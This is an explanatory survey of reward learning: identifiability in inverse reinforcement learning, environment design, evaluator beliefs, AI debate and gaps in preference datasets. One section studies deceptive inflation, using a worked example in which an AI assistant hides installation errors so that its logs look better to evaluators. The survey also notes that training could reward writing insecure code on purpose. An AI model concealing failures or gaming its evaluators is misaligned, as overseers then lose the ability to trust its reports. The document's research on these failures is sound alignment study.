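The result also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and the action, taking the ramp has the same reward whatever happens next, so reward cannot be shifted between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues caution that this simplification may or may not be warranted. It is wrong for an owner who minds the robot ending up in the canal but doesn't mind it attempting the ramp. Designers could avoid this problem by making "in the canal" a separate state with its own reward, but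 then they would need data about that state.

### One environment or two

Leaving the next state out of the reward function creates a different problem, because potential shaping can then become harmful. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study demonstrators whose rewards depend only on state and action, and who choose better actions more often but not always the best one. As with the Bradley-Terry rule, how often they choose each action indicates how much better one action is than another.

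Even perfect knowledge of these frequencies in one environment leaves one free number per state. With ten states and four actions there are 40 rewards to learn. The four frequencies in each state add up to one, so they supply only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. Cao and colleagues show that the ten missing numbers are the values v(s) of the states, meaning the total that the demonstrator expects to collect from each state onwards. Any choice of v fits the behaviour if the rewards are

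r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the frequency of action a in state s, λ measures how random the choices are, and the sum runs over next states, weighted by their probabilities T. The demonstrator's choices depend on both an action's immediate reward and the future rewards it makes possible, and observing them in one environment is not enough to separate the two. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

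A small example shows why the free numbers matter. The robot waits either at the depot or at the kerb, and at each step it can stay or switch. The owner doesn't care where it waits, so all four rewards are zero and a demonstration uses both actions equally often. With γ at 0.5, these rewards explain the same behaviour:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| At the depot | 0 | −2 |
| At the kerb | 2 | 4 |

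They correspond to a value of 0 for the depot and 4 for the kerb. At the depot, switching gives −2 plus future rewards worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it ties with staying. At the kerb, staying gives 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and switching gives 4 with no further reward, so they tie again. Suppose it snows, and every attempt to switch fails half the time. The owner still doesn't care, but under the second set of rewards an attempt to leave the kerb gives 4 even when it fails. Trying to leave is now worth about 5.3, against 4.7 for staying one step longer, so a robot with these rewards would keep trying to leave the kerb until it succeeded.

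A demonstration in the snow would rule out those rewards, because the owner would go on using both actions equally often. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two environments, or with two discount factors, fix the reward up to an added constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". This means roughly that no change in the values of states could account for the behaviour in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a rank test that designers can run before collecting any demonstrations:

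1. For each action, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices T₁ and T₂, with one row and one column for each state.
2. Place I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Stack the results for all actions and find the rank.
4. With S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2S − 1.

For the robot with two waiting places, the target rank is 3. Demonstrations in dry weather and in snow together reach this target, while two demonstrations in dry weather give a rank of only 2. The test needs accurate transition probabilities because small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues provide a safety margin for estimated probabilities.

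Two environments with unrelated dynamics are usually enough to identify the reward. In 100 trials with randomly generated transitions, 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues always got the required rank of 35. Real environments have more structure, and adding more environments can't always overcome it. A variable is exogenous if the agent's actions don't affect it, as with the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. A robot can't make it rain, so a bonus for every rainy hour would not change what it does. The owner could fill this gap by comparing a delivery in the rain with the same delivery in sunshine.

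The gap is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations in two environments are enough for optimal behaviour in a third exactly when demonstrations in the third would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid of 100 squares with four possible wind directions, giving 400 states, where the wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under a new pattern. A mistaken liking for rain would start to matter if the delivery robot could choose which city to work in.

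Assuming that the reward depends on a known list of features can also make it identifiable. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts by itself, the rank was 552, short of the target of 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, the capital stock and investment. This made the reward exactly identifiable, though as usual the result depends on the list being right.

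### An experimenter who controls the environment

Since two environments can reveal much more than one, the natural next step is to choose them deliberately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how much this can reveal, assuming that the agent always acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state.

"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" separates representational from experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability arises because different numbers can describe the same incentives. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes no behaviour in any environment, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) are equivalent. A reward that is the same everywhere is a special case because it makes all behaviour optimal, so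 no observation can exclude it. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains because the experimenter hasn't tried the right environments. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or a square y on the way may have a smaller reward. Moving the walls settles which is true. Another maze can show that the agent prefers y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, which limits how much more x can be worth.

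Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics at all can remove experimental unidentifiability to any desired precision. On a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1, the number of environments needed to learn the rewards of d states to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). The method is a pair of binary searches:

1. Group the states in pairs. In each state, one action stays put and the other moves to its partner, so the agent's choice shows which of the two is better. Keep the better states, pair them again and repeat until one is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
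2. Change the dynamics so that an agent that enters the best or the worst state stays there for good.
3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for good and a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α.
4. If the agent gambles, make the gamble worse in the next environment. If it stays, make the gamble better. Each round halves the range in which the state's reward can lie.

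If a state has a reward of 0.3, the agent accepts a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the best state, refuses one with 25 percent and accepts one with 37.5 percent, so the reward must lie between 0.25 and 0.375. The searches for all states run in parallel. For 100 states, they take 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to narrow every remaining reward to a range of less than 0.01 by repeated halving.

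These gambles measure how strong a preference is without relying on slips, so the result doesn't depend on the form of the noise. The method does assume that the agent knows the odds and maximizes its expected reward. It uses few environments, but the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state of each one, which adds up to a large number of choices. Nobody can give a depot a 37.5 percent chance of turning into the customer's doorstep, and Amin and Singh themselves consider such control unrealistic. Described gambles, covered in a later section, come closer to it.

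### Choosing from a limited set of environments

An experimenter limited to certain environments can at best try them all. They cannot resolve any ambiguity that remains after that, so the practical aim is to get most of the available information from few experiments. Amin and Singh track the consistent set, which contains all reward functions that fit the observations so far, and try to shrink its volume. In each round, their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in volume, whichever remaining reward function is the true one.

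The greedy algorithm, which picks the best next environment at each step, comes close to the best long-term plan here because each environment removes no more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier, a property known as submodularity. Let OPTₙ be the volume that the best possible plan with n experiments is sure to remove. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy algorithm removes at least OPTₙ − ε if it gets n × ln(OPTₙ/ε) experiments. About 46 experiments are therefore enough to come within 1 percent of the best plan with 10. The guarantee is relative only to other plans that use the same environments, so it does not show how close the result is to the truth. In practice, Amin and Singh also had to approximate the greedy choice by sampling candidate environments and rewards.

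They tried the method on mazes of 10 by 10 squares in which the experimenter placed the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the other 94 had none. The discount factor was 0.8. The table gives the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations in which the experimenter saw the agent's full policy in each maze.

| How the experimenter chose mazes | Mazes tried | Largest error |
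|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Better of two random methods | 25 | 0.9691 |
| Greedy algorithm | 16 | 0.9678 |
| Greedy algorithm | 25 | 0.2687 |

The single-maze result is the best that Amin and Singh found among 100 random mazes with various settings of the fitting method. Even so, it was off by more than half the value of the best square. The errors of 0.97 are about as large as the reward of each of the five lesser squares, so those estimates could miss one of these squares altogether, whereas an error of 0.27 is too small for that. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, possibly because the mazes they usually produced provided no further information. The test favoured the greedy algorithm, because the simulated agent never made a mistake and walls can change a maze a great deal.

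Later work makes the choice of environments more practical. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that chooses mazes one after another for an expert who walks to the nearest goal while avoiding lava. From the expert's demonstrations, the method recovered the positions of all the goals and most of the lava.

Designers can use the same idea when people answer comparisons. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, point out that the dynamics determine both which trajectories are feasible and which features anyone can observe. In one example, a delivery robot must learn how its user weighs distance against types of terrain. Their method searches over possible environments, for instance by turning a grass path into gravel. In each environment, it samples several sets of weights that are still plausible, works out the best route under each set, and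 finds the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative about the weights. The user then compares the most informative pair found across all the environments searched. In their experiments, this gave more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and users reported less mental effort.

The choice between demonstrations and comparisons depends on how much feedback is available. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a small environment. With five pieces of feedback of one type, demonstrations narrowed the set of rewards consistent with the feedback most, because each one implies that the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, because they also rank poor behaviours against each other. Larian and colleagues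 also show that even unlimited feedback of any type leaves ambiguity if it all comes from one environment. Their algorithm therefore picks environments first, then feedback within them. The rewards it taught led to better behaviour in new environments than those taught by spreading the same feedback budget evenly. However, they study teaching, where whoever selects the feedback already knows the true reward, so designers who are still trying to learn that reward can't select feedback as well.

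*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers designers who don't know the reward and have a fixed list of environments. The paper assumes that changing the environment is easy compared with getting a demonstration, as when a laboratory changes the weight of an object that a skilled operator has to move by remote control. The method first cycles through all the environments until the estimate of the reward is reasonably reliable. It then collects demonstrations in the environment that would add the most information where the existing demonstrations provide the least.

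Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n. This rate does not depend on how many environments are on the list, but their bound on the length of the first phase grows in proportion to that number. In their experiments, a much shorter first phase worked well, and the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally good reward. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal up to a known amount of randomness. A less capable demonstrator adds an error proportional to its shortfall.

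The loss may never fall to zero for environments outside the list, because some directions can be unlearnable in every listed environment. For example, if short cuts in every listed district pass one home for each ten minutes they save, then adding more such districts would not separate the value of time from the value of privacy, even if their hills, traffic and kerbs differ.

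## Checking whether people can judge what they are shown

A new environment lets designers show more scenarios, but a scenario is only useful if people can tell what happened in it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers believed the hand was holding it and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

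People misjudge scenarios for several reasons. Designers can often find the reason by changing one thing and asking the same question again:

| Why the owner misjudges a trip | Example | What to change before asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the outcome is hidden | The video doesn't show where the robot's camera points | Show what the camera recorded |
| The owner lacks time or expertise | The recording lasts eight hours, or is a file of camera angles | Allow more time, or ask a specialist |
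| The owner overlooks a feature | The camera visibly points at a bedroom, but the owner is watching the traffic | Name the feature |

In all three cases, the owner answers according to what they believe the difference vector is, and they may be wrong. Designers who take the answer at face value may learn nothing about a value, or learn something false.

### When part of the outcome is hidden

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an evaluator who sees only observations, such as a log. From these, the evaluator assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might have occurred and calculates the average return under those probabilities. The evaluator then chooses between two logs by the Bradley-Terry rule, using these averages in place of the true returns. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this guesswork, so it fits a reward function to how good the behaviour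 looks to the evaluator and then trains the system to look as good as possible.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the evaluator. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also discard error messages during the attempt, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6.

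If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. If they consider both equally likely, they value this log at −2, the average of the returns for stopping (1) and for a hidden failure (−5). A log with an open failure is worth −4. The evaluator therefore prefers the log of a hidden failure to the log of an open one 88 percent of the time, although the hidden failure is worse.

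The table compares the assistant's plans for two evaluators. In the first case, the evaluator is the one just described and the installation succeeds half the time. In the second case, the evaluator is more suspicious and believes that a log without CUDA hides a failure 90 percent of the time, and the installation succeeds 10 percent of the time.

| Plan after installing the driver | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
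|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the plan that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates its returns by more on average. Here the overestimate is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, compared with zero for the best plan.

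In the second case the assistant should stop, but training favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure at least shows that the assistant is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, in which the evaluator underestimates the assistant less than under the reference policy, but the true return is also lower. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a system can meet either one just because training rewarded it for looking good.

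More suspicion helps in the first case. If the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6, they value the ambiguous log below −4, and hiding errors no longer gives an advantage. In the second case, no amount of suspicion makes stopping look best, because an attempt that hides errors produces at worst the same log as stopping and at best a log of success.

Lang and colleagues consider the case where the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not optimal, and the optimal policy is not among those that look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about the environment would make estimates that are right on average, so neither would occur, but such an evaluator would have little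 need to look at the log.

### What remains unknown when designers know the beliefs

Designers who knew what the evaluator believed could attribute each answer to the events the evaluator had in mind. This would remove one source of error, but some ambiguity can remain. Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited answers, designers can determine the return function only up to a constant and any change that comes from a reward function for the states and averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. They write the set of such changes as ker B ∩ im Γ, where B turns returns into believed averages and Γ turns rewards into returns.

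In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator sees that log and thinks the two settings are equally likely. Adding 10 to the reward for success with hidden errors and subtracting 10 from the reward for success with open logging leaves the average reward unchanged. No answer can rule out these rewards, and an assistant trained on them would hide its errors.

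Designers can sometimes learn the value of a hidden outcome if enough of the other observations are unambiguous. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, another software package, and success leaves no message unless the assistant turns on long, detailed logs that the evaluator would rather not read. A log with no message could mean that NumPy is installed or that the assistant never tried. The other logs have only one explanation each, and together they determine the value of not trying. Designers who know the evaluator's belief can then work out the value of a success with no message from the average of the two values.

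Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four settings, while a version that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, the assistant still hid errors. One of the three successes was also in a CUDA setting where ambiguity remained, and they attribute it to luck. They also prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. However, it is difficult to know people's beliefs even approximately. They suggest that designers could instead observe some behaviours fully and the rest only partially, which takes fewer resources.

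### When evaluators see everything but don't understand it

People rarely assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, so Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator only estimates how strongly each feature is present. This assumption also covers evaluators who see the entire outcome, such as someone who reads every line of an attempted mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

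Lack of time has similar effects. An evaluator who needs an hour to spot an error may do no better than a novice when given only a minute. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models misled people with limited time or competence into overrating the models' performance on question-answering and programming tasks.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator scores several pieces of code, including a valid one with a vulnerability that they don't notice. Its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator scores it as if they were (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator notices no vulnerabilities in any of the pieces, their scores are compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A system trained on a reward function with a positive weight could learn to write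 insecure code on purpose.

Adding a second piece of code in which the evaluator notices the vulnerability solves the problem, but only if the designers know that the evaluator missed the one in the first piece. Suppose the evaluator gives 4 points for valid code and deducts 6 for a vulnerability they notice. They score the first piece 4 and the second −2. Designers who assume that the evaluator noticed both vulnerabilities would fit the average score of 1 and conclude that the evaluator deducts 3 points for a vulnerability instead of 6.

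Researchers can find out what evaluators miss by planting known flaws and asking evaluators to list the problems they found before giving a score. This gives an error rate for each feature. The researchers must already know where the flaws are, so this check works less well for flaws that no expert can reliably detect.

Lang and Forré propose a more ambitious method for cases where nobody can list the features people use. A large AI model would represent the outcome in its internal features, and the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would estimate what people believe about the outcome. The inferred returns would be correct if a linear map translates the model's features into the human ones, for both the real outcome and the believed one, and if the believed outcomes span all the possible ones. Lang and Forré did not test the method, and they call the simulation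 of human beliefs its most speculative part. A model that can imitate a person's answers may still represent the truth internally, and the estimated beliefs would then include things the evaluators missed.

### When evaluators overlook a feature

An evaluator may be able to see and understand a feature but still not consider it. Merker and colleagues call their number for how much attention a feature gets its rationality weight, β, and they set it separately for each question:

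P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁w₁d₁ + β₂w₂d₂ + … + βₖwₖdₖ)))

Here d is the difference vector and w contains the person's weights. If the two options agree on every feature with a positive β, the sum is zero whatever the weights are. The person then chooses at random, so their answer contains no information.

Suppose the robot's designers show the owner a careless trip and a careful trip on the same road, and ask them to judge only privacy. Both trips film the same number of homes, so the owner has to choose at random, even though they care a lot about damaged parcels.

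Directing attention can also make a question more useful. The short cut in the district saves ten minutes and films one home, so designers can learn only the total weight on time and privacy from ordinary answers. An owner who judged the short cut on privacy alone would answer as if the difference vector were (0, 0, 1), and would choose it 27 percent of the time. In principle, this lets designers separate two weights that they can't separate with ordinary questions about the district's streets. This works only if people can ignore the saved time completely, and if designers know how often people make mistakes when they judge a single feature. If the owner's choices became more consistent because the task was simpler, the designers would overestimate the weight on privacy.

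Merker and colleagues' robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies which features the person neglected. It keeps what it learned about the other features but drops its estimates for the neglected ones, so that its questions focus on them. It can also tell the person which features to consider when they answer. The researchers simulated 20 configurations across two scenes, varying which features the demonstrator neglected. Compared with a standard method for choosing questions, dropping the misleading estimates improved the reward of the robot's chosen movements by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and a person. In that case, the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

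These gains came from revising the robot's starting beliefs, without instructing the person. Instructions helped less consistently. When the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, their benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the robot couldn't learn from answers about that feature alone how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

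Each of the 12 participants in their user study tried all four combinations of revised or unrevised starting beliefs, with or without instructions. In each combination, they answered ten comparisons about the distance to a laptop and ten about the distance to a person. Both the revised beliefs and the instructions significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants also found instructed questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference for instructions. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

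The study supports the method under favourable conditions. The researchers told participants which goals to pursue and showed them three good examples, so the results show how well the method recovers assigned values from people's answers. People may be less clear about their own values. The robot also started with the correct list of neglected features, which in practice it would have to infer.

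### When the options are too close to call

Some questions are difficult because the person would be almost equally happy with either option. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate, given only that the best speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. A method designed to eliminate half the possible speeds would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody could tell the difference.

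They recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer before asking, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given the weights)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for an answer that is certain. The first term is high if the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is low if the person can answer confidently.

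Suppose the delivery robot's designers think that the weights (3, −2, −1) and (1, −2, 1) are equally likely. They can ask about pairs of equally short routes in the town, one of which passes no homes:

| Homes on the other route | Chance of choosing the other route, for each set of weights | Designers' uncertainty (bits) | Owner's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
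| 0 | 0.50 or 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 or 0.73 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.05 or 0.95 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The designers can't predict the answer to any of these questions, but only the last is easy for the owner. The older method, volume removal, gives all three the same score because it scores a question only by how evenly the answers are expected to split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options always ties for the highest possible score under this method. Volume removal works in practice partly because approximate searches tend to find other questions.

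User studies tested two simulated tasks with 15 people and a physical robot task with 12. Participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Letting people answer "about equal" helped too, reducing the number of wrong answers in simulations.

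The formula measures difficulty only through a model of how the person chooses. An owner who overlooks the camera would find the question about three homes as hard as the question about none, but the first question still counts as easy under the formula. Designers therefore need to check that people notice and understand the features before using information gain to choose among the questions.

### Whether assistance widens what people can judge

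All these limits might shrink if AI systems helped people evaluate. Designers could use decomposition, which splits a hard judgement into smaller ones. They could also have an AI system write a critique listing possible flaws, or have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in a debate before a person decides.

Decomposition mainly addresses a lack of time. Nobody can carefully read an installation log of ten thousand lines, but several people could each check a part. Someone still has to judge whether the parts add up to a good result, and dividing the work cannot recover an error message missing from the log.

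Critiques can point out a feature the evaluator overlooked and explain why it matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critiques also sometimes described flaws that did not exist, so an evaluator who cannot check a critique may come to believe something false.

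Debate has more evidence from controlled studies with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts for five conditions. Participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. They chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

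| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was a modest 57.6 percent. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate condition, and with so few, that score could still result from guessing. This group also started well below 50 percent, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Voting raised accuracy further, but group discussion after the debate did not.

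*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on a more familiar topic by having human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views assess factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved on a single AI adviser by 10 percent overall. Judges with mainstream views gained 15.2 percent, while sceptical judges, whose starting beliefs were more often wrong, gained 4.7 percent.

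Both studies compare debate with a single adviser, and the result depends on how that adviser behaves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that debate has beaten consultancy when the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time. It reports two studies in which people consulted a capable model that was free to give its own answer. None of the forms of assistance tested gave an overall advantage over this, and the paper reports no known public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any had. If a model is usually right and honest, asking it directly may work as well as an elaborate procedure. If designers worry that the model is trying to mislead people, a consultant assigned to argue for a false answer is a better test.

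Evaluators need more than good arguments to judge outcomes they can't see. Carro and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't. When debaters and judges had the same information, debate did not consistently outperform having judges answer directly. An AI system that can inspect the discarded error messages could therefore help an evaluator who sees only the log, particularly if the evaluator can check what it reports. But debate can't supply the missing facts if the assistant never had access to them or nobody recorded them.

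All these studies tested factual claims, for which researchers know the correct answer, but questions about values have no answer key. An adviser who tells the owner that the camera filmed a bedroom corrects a belief about what happened, but one who argues that privacy hardly matters may change how much weight the owner gives privacy, which is what the designers wanted to measure. A majority vote can cancel individual errors about a fact, but it can also hide a real disagreement about values. Designers can reduce these risks by letting assistants present only evidence about what happened and by recording individual answers as well as the vote.

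Another option is to keep only the answers that people feel sure about. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 75.0 percent, but just 27.6 percent of the judgements remained. For questions about values, such a filter could create a new gap. If the owner is sure about time and damage but hesitates whenever privacy is involved, the filter would remove the questions that reveal how much privacy matters, even if the remaining answers are accurate.

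## Finding the values that existing feedback data leave out

Before writing their own questions, designers can look for gaps in public datasets, which already hold hundreds of thousands of human comparisons. Sometimes a value is missing because the limits on questions rule it out, but often it is missing because nobody has asked about it, which designers can fix.

### What people have compared so far

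An early audit, *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), examined hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected version of each conversation. Five researchers sorted 6,501 entries by the main value at stake:

| Main value | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Finding information for immediate use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
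| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of hh-rlhf and two other datasets. It labeled 1.76 percent of hh-rlhf as justice and rights, or about 3,000 of roughly 169,000 comparisons. In WebGPT Comparisons, a set of answers to factual questions, the share was 0.04 percent, or about eight of 19,578 entries. The 3,000 comparisons in hh-rlhf are still enough to learn a good deal from if the two replies in each differ in how they treat people's rights.

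The audit can't show whether they do, because its labels describe what a conversation is about. A request for help with buying a slave is labeled as justice regardless of which reply is better. The values appeared in almost identical proportions in the preferred and rejected versions, but this is weak evidence that the replies are alike, because the two versions are the same up to the final reply and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each.

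Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, checked 334,610 pairs of replies from six public datasets for differences on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each value, a language model estimated how likely a judge committed to that value would be to prefer each reply. A pair counted as relevant to the value if the two probabilities differed by at least 0.5. By this measure, 82 percent of the pairs were relevant to at least one value. But the researchers could assign 4,000 pairs each to only 49 of the 66 values. The other 17 are scarce in the data rather than absent, since the quota was high and no pair could count towards two values.

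The values people say they hold in general can also differ from those they mention when comparing replies. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the HelpSteer 2 dataset and in survey answers from PRISM, a dataset described below. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of the HelpSteer 2 records and 11.5 percent of the PRISM ones. For safety, the figures were 2.5 and 10.7 percent. Keyword counts are crude, and people explaining one choice write differently from people describing an ideal assistant. Still, a designer who had only the HelpSteer 2 reasons would have little evidence about how people value fairness.

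### Absent, equal or entangled

A value can be missing from feedback data in three ways, and each has a different repair:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The value never comes up | All the prompts are factual questions | Write new prompts |
| Both replies treat it alike | A grieving user gets two secular replies | Write more varied replies |
| It varies only together with something else | The more accurate reply is always longer | Vary the two separately |

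The example of the grieving user comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which studied how often replies are too alike. The study asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies written to express different values. Within every country, people differed widely in whether they favored traditional or secular values, and in whether they favored an emphasis on security or on self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, and matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of four replies from the same model expressed traditional values, or none emphasized security.

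Even feedback data collected to capture disagreement can leave out values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people described their preferences and then rated replies from 21 models, often in conversations about values or controversial topics. Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and replies but had a language model pick the reply in each pair that better fitted a chosen value, such as tradition. Models trained on these choices hardly moved towards the value. The same language model also scored the trained models, which suggests that the replies, rather than disagreement among people, caused the failure.

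The values had been missing through neglect, and the researchers fixed this simply by telling one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent. Fine-tuned models then beat the originals on the chosen value about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with political topics such as immigration and abortion. In standard preference datasets, preferred and rejected replies supported, opposed or stayed neutral on these topics in nearly the same proportions. This is compatible with the finding that 82 percent of pairs differ in some value, because the two studies use "value" differently. Many of the 66 values concern an assistant's manner, such as avoiding padding or a preachy tone, and two replies can differ in these while taking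 the same position on immigration.

Entangled values are harder to spot, because the data seem to cover them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 PRISM replies rated by 1,396 people. Among replies to the same prompt, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for the other measured features. People also perceived longer replies as more factual. A reward function fitted to such ratings could therefore credit length with some of the value people place on facts, or the reverse.

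How much this matters depends on how strongly the features are correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, separating their weights takes about five times as many answers (1/(1 − 0.9²)) as if they were uncorrelated. PRISM is less extreme than the robot's district, where no number of answers could separate the weight on time from the weight on filmed homes. Chen and colleagues found that people who prioritised an attribute tended to favour models that others rated highly on it, even after accounting for the models' general quality.

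The same study shows that a weight near zero doesn't always mean people don't care about a value. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, yet phrases expressing caution had almost no effect on their ratings of replies. The number of cautious phrases was a poor measure of safety, because it barely predicted how safe participants found a reply.

Entanglement also arises when people like something only for what it leads to. An owner might prefer to see the robot charging because a charged robot can deliver parcels. A robot that learned to value charging for its own sake might never leave the charger. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for one simple environment that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment.

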